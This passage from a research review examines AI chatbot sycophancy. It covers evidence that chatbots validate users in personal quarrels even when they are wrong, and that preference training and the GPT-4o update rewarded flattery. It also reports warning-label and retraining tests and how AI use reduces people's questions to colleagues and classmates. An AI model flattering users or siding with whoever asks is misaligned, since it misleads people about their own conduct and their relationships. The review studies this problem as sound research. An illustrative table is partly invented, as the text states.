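| Getting reassurance about one's approach | 4.05 | 3.89 | 0.17 |
| Brainstorming | 4.00 | 3.59 | 0.41 |
| Getting feedback on the work | 3.91 | 3.65 | 0.26 |
| Looking up information | 3.68 | 3.56 | 0.12 |

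Only the declines for brainstorming and feedback were too large to be explained by chance. The decline was smallest for looking up information, though it should have been largest there if AI mainly took over trivial questions. This is partly because people were already reluctant to bother a colleague to look something up. The decline was largest for brainstorming, even though a colleague might well think of something the AI wouldn't. After using an AI to brainstorm, people wanted a colleague's input only slightly more than they did when looking up a fact. One participant said the AI's ideas were more reliable than those of coworkers.

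With or without AI, people wanted a colleague's input most when they needed reassurance. One participant said a colleague who had worked on the same project could offer context and validation that an AI could not fully replicate. However, the scenarios didn't describe a flattering AI, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that an agreeable AI is good at this kind of support.

Ratings were 0.31 points higher when the AI conversation took place in a shared workspace, where colleagues could see it, than when it was private. This difference was larger than the average effect of using AI. Participants said that a colleague who could see the conversation would already know the background and see that they had tried to solve the problem themselves. It made no clear difference whether the AI assisted with the task or did all of it, or whether it had access to the company's own documents.

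All of these results concern intentions. Participants typically spent 37 seconds on a scenario about an invented colleague, and they might act quite differently on a busy afternoon. Everyone also read scenarios with and without AI, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The study included only people who already used AI at work several times a week and didn't distrust it, so the results may not apply to more reluctant users.

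### Students and their classmates

Some students say asking AI has already replaced asking one another. Hou, Man and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities in 2024 for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Thirteen said help from other students now often passes through AI. One said that if you admit you are struggling, someone will probably reply, "Oh, just ChatGPT that instead." Another puts her friends' questions to ChatGPT and passes on the answers, and they thank her for her help. A third said that he and his friends mostly don't ask one another about problems ChatGPT can solve, though he misses the camaraderie of suffering through an assignment together.

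One of the students never used AI but kept receiving its answers, because her friends sent them when she asked for a hint. So people can lose the benefit of a friend's reasoning without consulting an AI themselves. Friends who pass on AI answers also make second opinions less independent. If the woman checks her chatbot's verdict with a friend who then asks the same chatbot, she is consulting the same source twice without knowing it.

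These are the impressions of 17 volunteers whom the researchers had asked about social effects, so they can't show how common the change is. Even before ChatGPT, students didn't ask classmates every question they had. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024), one student described feeling "really bad" about repeatedly asking for help, and trying to give about as much help as he received. Students like him now ask ChatGPT some questions they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

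A much larger trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), had more favorable results. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses, including tutors, coaches and simulated business meetings. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. Among about 7,200 students, those with the tools scored roughly 0.3 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI.

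Attendance, participation and similar measures of engagement did not detectably change, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop of a third of a standard deviation. Six of the 25 instructors who used the tools mentioned changes in how students sought help from people. One received fewer emails about course logistics and fewer office-hour visits. A student was glad not to have to go to office hours "for every single minuscule question."

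So students can ask their instructors less and still learn more, at least with tools that instructors designed, many of which gave an answer only after students attempted the problem. But the trial didn't count conversations between classmates, which the students in the interviews missed.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

Question-and-answer websites record what people ask one another. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer strangers' questions for free. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 reduced posting there by 15.6% relative to four sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT, such as Stack Overflow's Russian and Chinese counterparts.

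The decline has since become much steeper. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2025 the number of questions about 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. They also had an AI sort a sample of questions about Python, the site's most popular language, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

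The number of hard questions can fall even as their share rises, so the larger share doesn't show that AI replaces only the easy ones. For every 100 questions that programmers would have posted under the old trend, they now post 20. If the Python percentages apply to all 30 languages, basic questions have dropped from about 33 to about 1, and advanced ones from 15 to about 11. By this rough estimate, most of the lost questions were easy or of middling difficulty, but people have taken some of their hard questions elsewhere too. There is no sign that people are bringing more difficult problems to the site because of AI.

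Since this is not an experiment, other changes over the three years could have contributed. Han and colleagues checked an earlier period, from 2019 to 2022, and found no similar shift in what people asked about. They also cite research showing that Reddit, where people go more for conversation, had no comparable decline. People may have stopped going to strangers for technical answers without losing interest in talking to them. That is somewhat reassuring about friendship, but it may not apply to personal advice, because someone asking about a quarrel wants both an answer and a conversation.

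### Email, meetings and questions at work

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms in 2023 and 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into their email, documents and video meetings. Those who used it regularly spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. But they communicated about as much as before, replying to a similar number of email conversations and spending as much time in meetings.

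The researchers could not read the messages, so a worker might have stopped asking colleagues for help and still answered the same number of emails. Copilot was also new, and the typical worker had only one close colleague who had it. More than nine in ten developers surveyed for *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) also reported no change in how often they had meetings.

Heavier users describe more change. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Many now go first to Claude with questions they once took to colleagues. About half reported no change in how their team worked together, while others said they dealt with colleagues less. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came by with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster.

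Another employee sends 80 to 90% of questions to Claude but also asks "way more questions" than before, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much less they ask colleagues. Suppose someone used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now takes 80% of their questions to Claude. If they now ask 50 questions a week, their colleagues still get ten, but if they ask 20, their colleagues get four. Anthropic didn't report how many questions still go to colleagues. Its staff also knew their answers were not anonymous, and they work for the company that sells Claude.

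### Does it matter which advice comes first?

A direct test would randomly assign people to start by consulting an AI, asking another person or working out their own view. It would then record whom they ask next. No published experiment appears to have done this, though several test part of it.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied whether people saw AI or human opinions of a product first. They showed 278 people descriptions of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. Half the participants then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by a few actual reviews, and the rest saw the reviews first. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, and participants rated the product at every step.

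The AI summary moved people's opinions by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they saw it first, but by only 0.4 points when they had already read the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them before or after the summary. Participants generally ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes changed their opinions more.

If quarrels work the same way, hearing from a friend first would protect someone against a chatbot's verdict, and they would still consider a friend's view fairly if it came second. This is mildly reassuring for people who ask both. But the experiment showed everyone both sources, so nobody could stop after the first. People's pride also isn't at stake with a dog leash, and they might be much slower to abandon an early verdict that they had treated their sister well.

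Most experiments on AI advice can't test whether it matters that people ask AI first, because they use the same procedure as Tsuchiya and Baba's study of AI panels. Participants make their own prediction, see the AI's advice, and then decide. This measures well how far advice moves people, but it ensures that they think for themselves before seeing the advice, which someone who opens a chatbot while still angry may not do.

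Consulting an AI may also make people less aware that they need more advice. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive AI advice become much less willing to admit they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they can earn money by being accurate. People who think they know the answer have little reason to ask anyone else, but the experiments did not measure whether participants asked other people.

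Whether people ask AI or other people first might matter less if they paid little attention to the AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided about a donation after talking to an AI or another person, or after receiving no advice. They rated the AI as more trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser, but their donations did not differ. These ratings could help explain why people go to an AI first, but they don't show that people would prefer it to a friend who knows the situation. Because each participant had at most one adviser, the experiment also can't show whether consulting the AI would have discouraged them from asking someone else.

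### Replacing people or sparing them

Much of this evidence also fits a more hopeful explanation, which is that AI may mostly take over questions that people were embarrassed to ask and colleagues were tired of answering, leaving more time for the conversations that matter. One Anthropic employee said that Claude had reduced his dependence on his team by 80%, but that "the last 20% is crucial" and he still talks to them about it. The disappearing basic questions on Stack Overflow and the emails about course logistics also fit this explanation.

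Using AI might even lead people to seek each other out. Chow and colleagues cite research in which workers who often used AI were lonelier, but also felt a greater need for company and helped their coworkers more. In the experiment by Lira Luttges and colleagues, people who had questioned an AI playing a political opponent were slightly more willing to talk to a real opponent. A chatbot could help the woman work out what she wants to ask her cousin, or give her the courage to ask it.

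But asking people small questions can have social value apart from the answers. A new employee who asks where to find last year's budget also learns who is friendly and who knows the history of the project, so she has someone to tell if she later makes a serious mistake. If an AI answers all her small questions, she may not feel able to approach anyone about the mistake. Students in Hou and colleagues' study describe something similar, and Han and colleagues worry that beginners are losing the easy problems through which they used to join the community. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether they later lacked someone to turn to.

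The hopeful explanation also fits personal advice less well than technical questions. Whether the woman was cruel to her sister is not a routine question that her friends would be glad to avoid. Chow and colleagues' results suggest that even at work, people may want less help from colleagues on creative tasks as well as simple ones. The people who felt they had talked enough after a conversation with an agreeable AI had been seeking advice on a personal situation.

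Both explanations predict that people will ask one another fewer routine questions, so finding such a fall doesn't help to choose between them. Counting important conversations would help. Their number should fall if AI replaces people, stay about the same if AI only filters out trivial questions, and rise if AI sends people on to others. Researchers would need this count because the average question that still reaches a friend will seem more serious in all three cases.

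An experiment could test whether asking AI first replaces asking people by recruiting people who are in the middle of a quarrel or a difficult decision. The researchers would randomly assign them to talk to an AI first, write down their own view before using the AI, talk to a friend first, or not use AI at all. Half of those using AI would get an agreeable version and half a neutral one, to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of consulting an AI. Over the next two weeks, everyone would report who they had talked to about the problem and whether that person had disagreed with them.

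Suppose 60% of people without AI would talk to somebody about such a problem within two weeks. A study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 in each of their four groups, so a study of this kind is feasible.

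## Whether users choose agreement, and what warnings and redesign change

Most of the effects described so far appeared after a single conversation or a few weeks of use. Whether they grow will depend partly on how much agreement people want from a chatbot and how much companies supply. If users always preferred the more flattering of two chatbots, competition would push every company toward flattery. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether users have this preference.

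### Which chatbot people want to go back to

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 Americans try all three kinds of AI from their three-week study. Each person described a situation they wanted advice on, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the agreeable AI, the neutral one and the challenging one, in random order. Participants knew them only as Models A, B and C. When the researchers asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable AI, compared with the third expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the neutral and challenging versions.

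People who picked the agreeable AI were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real quarrels, people who talked to the agreeable AI rated the quality of its replies about 9% higher than people who talked to the critical one rated theirs. They also trusted it 8 to 9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again. The two groups described their AI as objective or unbiased about equally often. Someone looking for a fair outside opinion could therefore choose a flattering AI without realizing it.

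According to the Korean blog Prism Agenda (2026), Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular chatbot without special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. That shows they put in more effort, but it doesn't show that they reached better decisions. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

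The appeal of an agreeable AI doesn't seem to fade quickly. Over the three weeks of Ibrahim and colleagues' longer study, people came to feel slightly more understood by their AI. This feeling grew faster with the agreeable AI than with the neutral one, even though neither had any memory of earlier conversations.

### A taste for some agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not favor extra flattery. After each conversation, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was, and to say whether they wanted the same one for a later task. Participants had a reason to answer honestly because some of them got what they asked for.

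People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one (by 0.07 points) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The quality of the model mattered more. People rated the newer GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o and were about 5 percentage points more likely to want it again.

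These results can fit with the others if people like a moderate amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level they like best. An invented formula shows how this could work:

liking = 5 − ((support − 65) ÷ 30)²

Here "support" is the percentage of a chatbot's arguments that favor the user. Liking peaks at 5 when support is 65% and falls on either side. Conlon and Schwardmann measured the last two percentages in the table, and the rest is made up.

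| Chatbot | Support | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20% | 2.75 |
| Balanced | 50% | 4.75 |
| Ordinary | 62% | 4.99 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | 4.84 |

Researchers would conclude that people love flattery if they compared the more sycophantic chatbot with the critical one, because it scores two points higher, but that people slightly dislike flattery if they compared it with the ordinary one. The real differences were much smaller than in this example, but the studies did make different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared extra agreement with the ordinary amount. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a neutral AI, but they had removed its approving language, so nobody could choose a chatbot that approved some of the time. Hall and Hart's results also fit, since people liked an ordinary chatbot about as much as one told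 to validate them.

How much agreement people want may also depend on the subject. They may want good arguments about a tax bill but comfort after a quarrel. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were less interested in talking to an AI about moral decisions than about other decisions. None of these experiments offered people several levels of agreement about the same quarrel, which would show whether they prefer more agreement when talking about themselves.

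Even if people prefer a moderate amount of agreement, that amount may still be harmful. Ordinary chatbots in 2025 approved of people's conduct in quarrels about as often as Cheng and colleagues' agreeable chatbot did. If users are happy with that level, companies have no commercial reason to raise or lower it.

People may also feel differently once they see how they use AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat AI as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. In 68,000 publicly available prompts, this use became more common between 2023 and 2026, and it was more common among younger users. Another 52 people donated their chat histories. They were often unaware that they used AI this way, and were dissatisfied when the researchers showed them. However, people who donate their chat histories may be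 unusually reflective, and their dissatisfaction may not lead them to change their habits.

### How much agreement companies supply

To find out whether chatbots are becoming more agreeable, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the version with extra instructions. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 sycophancy has risen only slightly, and that rise could be due to chance. If the rise is real and continues, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with extra instructions.

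This test covered only first replies, and many of the tasks were about money. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an analysis of tens of thousands of real conversations in which sycophancy was most common in relationship advice. A flat trend on tasks about money may not extend to advice about relationships.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested 11 models on 1,591 Reddit disputes in which commenters had judged the poster not at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each dispute from the other person's side, then asked every model to judge both versions. A model that tells both people they were not at fault is siding with whoever is asking. This design avoids the weakness of the earlier Reddit test, which used only posters whom commenters had blamed.

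On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of disputes, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. But the rate varied widely between models. It was 15% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for one of Meta's Llama models. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, but the variation suggests that companies have considerable control over how readily their chatbots take the user's side.

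Some of the pressure toward agreement comes from the training data. Cheng and colleagues also examined collections of paired replies that developers use to train models to match people's preferences. Among replies to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In a 2024 paper quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic researchers similarly described sycophancy as "likely driven in part by human preference judgments."

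The most public failure was the overly flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing three days later. According to Prism Agenda's summary of OpenAI's account, a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had weakened an older signal that limited flattery. The company also thought the chatbot's memory of its users might have made the flattery worse. In its review, OpenAI added that the small number of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. A company that judges a chatbot mainly by whether people enjoy it can easily miss this kind of fault.

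OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time, and not to change their position on a factual question just because the user has stated a view. In October 2025 it added a section on supporting users' ties to other people and not encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also rules out flattery and trying to maximize engagement or reliance, but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to help them find other sources too.

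These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Cheng and colleagues point out that OpenAI explicitly claimed to have minimized sycophancy in GPT-5 when it released the model, yet GPT-5 still scored high on several of their measures. By Anthropic's standard, the people who were dissatisfied with their own chat histories had relied on AI in a way they did not endorse on reflection.

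### A warning above the chat

If companies don't fix the problem, they could at least warn people about it. Lawmakers in California and New York have taken up proposals of this kind. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (June 2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested whether warnings help. They randomly assigned 2,610 people to four groups of roughly 650. Each person discussed a real conflict with an agreeable version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages.

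One group saw no label. For the others, a banner stayed above the chat throughout. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third repeated this warning and added that such behavior had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table gives effect sizes compared with the group that saw no banner:

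| Banner | Trust in the AI's morals | AI seems objective | Wish to use it again | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree wrongly | −0.18 | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| It may agree wrongly and do harm | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The first banner, the kind that recent legislative proposals have focused on, had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings made people trust the AI a little less and see it as less objective. But the changes in how right people felt, and in their willingness to repair the relationship, were all too small to rule out chance.

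But the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The longest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 and feeling in the right by 0.09, which are similar effects, although only the first is statistically clear. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about, and the margins of error are wide enough that either warning could have reduced feeling in the right by more than that. There is firmer evidence that the longest warning did little to improve willingness to repair, since it could have raised it by 0.09 at most.

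Even so, the warnings had little effect. In Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment, people felt roughly 0.6 more in the right after talking to an agreeable AI than after talking to a critical one. A reduction of 0.09 would undo only about a seventh of that difference. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study of political discussions in which warnings didn't stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident.

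One possible reason is that the warnings didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings also drew people to the agreeable AI when they had a choice. Another is that people tend to think a bias affects others more than themselves. The wording may also be too vague, because a banner with the word "may" gives people no idea how much to discount the chatbot's agreement. Warnings helped the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model, but those users could work out from the replies how sycophantic the chatbot was. Researchers could test a banner that stated how often the chatbot sides with people who are in the wrong.

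The warnings might still help by slightly reducing people's wish to return. Letting users choose a style would probably help fewer people, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that most would choose the agreeable one.

### Changing the replies

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of making models less sycophantic. They compared the models' replies with people's replies to the same messages, so the aim was to bring the models' rate of agreement closer to the human rate, not to eliminate it.

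Models instructed to be less validating withheld support even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" didn't solve this, because the models then applied the instruction to nearly every message or to hardly any.

Asking for two opposite perspectives worked better against models' tendency to accept the user's description of events. If a man writes that his girlfriend is a "psycho", for example, the model may sympathize without asking what she did. In disputes where Reddit users had blamed the poster, GPT-4o normally accepted the poster's framing 34 percentage points more often than people did. The instruction reduced the gap to 16 points.

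Users can also rewrite their messages in the third person, so that "I quarreled with my sister" becomes "a woman quarreled with her sister." In the same disputes, GPT-4o validated posters 76 percentage points more often than humans did before this change, and 32 points more often after it. But the model accepted the poster's framing slightly more often than before, so switching to the third person doesn't help much if the story is still one-sided.

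Retraining was more effective at reducing validation. The researchers collected pairs of replies, one validating and one not, and trained a small Llama model to prefer whichever matched what people had done. On general requests for advice, the model went from validating users 59 points more often than people did to 12 points less often. The same method failed to make the model question users' framing, which is a serious limitation when a chatbot is given only one side of a quarrel.

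A simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which Prism Agenda also describes, tested the simpler method of instructing eight models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user. Across 1,280 conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs, this instruction reduced endorsements of those beliefs by about 74%.

These tests measured what the models wrote, not how it affected readers. The nearest evidence about people is mixed. Users of Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral AI were more satisfied with their social lives than users of the agreeable one, but in the separate study of conflicts, users of the neutral AI were no better at considering the other person's point of view. A company could change its chatbot's replies a great deal without much changing how users think about their quarrels.

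### Asking users to think first

A chatbot could also ask people to write down their own view before it answers, or suggest that they talk to someone who knows the situation. The second idea might help, because in the experiment on Amazon products, an AI summary changed people's opinions less than half as much when they had already read other customers' reviews.

The first idea could backfire with a sycophantic chatbot, because the user's view gives it something to agree with. Having people write their view down privately would be safer. But everyone in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment stated a leaning first, and the ordinary chatbot still made their choices more moderate.

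*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Gero, 2026) describes a test of similar obstacles in writing tasks. Twenty-four people used a conventional chatbot and six versions that slowed them down, some by making them contribute something of their own and others by restricting access to the AI's text or altering it. All six made the work longer and more demanding, but also made people feel that the result was more their own. People adapted differently, and an obstacle that helped one person could hinder another. Someone upset about a quarrel might welcome a pause to think, or might switch to a chatbot that answers immediately.

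Another possibility is to help people check what a chatbot tells them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes research in which conversational chatbots made people more trusting even of badly wrong information, and tools for checking it made them more skeptical. But those tools check facts, and no website can tell the woman whether she was unfair to her sister. To check the chatbot's verdict, she would have to talk to someone who was there. At work, a shared chat that colleagues can see might make that easier, but few people would want their relatives to read what they had told a chatbot about them.

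### When disagreement is the wrong answer

Making chatbots disagree more can also do harm. Suppose 100 people describe their quarrels to a chatbot, and 60 of them are in the right. A chatbot that always agrees will misjudge 40 people, but one that always objects will misjudge 60. Some of those 60 mistakes could be serious. A woman whose husband controls all her money might ask whether it is selfish to open her own bank account. If the chatbot insists on making the husband's case, she may decide not to open one.

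Disagreement can also be paternalistic. Some users know that a chatbot is flattering them and enjoy it anyway. TechRadar quotes one who finds it sycophantic but says it "gives me dopamine hits." Adults are entitled to seek comfort, and a company that gives them criticism instead decides for them what they need. An expert on technology and mental health told TechRadar that validation can help people accept painful feelings, but becomes dangerous when it encourages harmful behavior.

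This is a good objection to a chatbot that always disagrees, but a less sycophantic one doesn't have to do that. It can accept that the woman is hurt by what her sister said without agreeing that her own reply was fair. It can also tell her that it has heard only one side, which is true and doesn't insult her. The paternalism objection is weaker against this kind of chatbot because users can still ask it for comfort, whereas they can't get an honest opinion from one that always approves.

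Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a style closer to an interview, in which the chatbot asks questions that help people think through their situation instead of immediately validating them. Cheng and colleagues make a similar suggestion in *ELEPHANT*, but warn that a chatbot that always asked for clarification or evidence would be worse to talk to. They add that nobody has worked out when it should ask.
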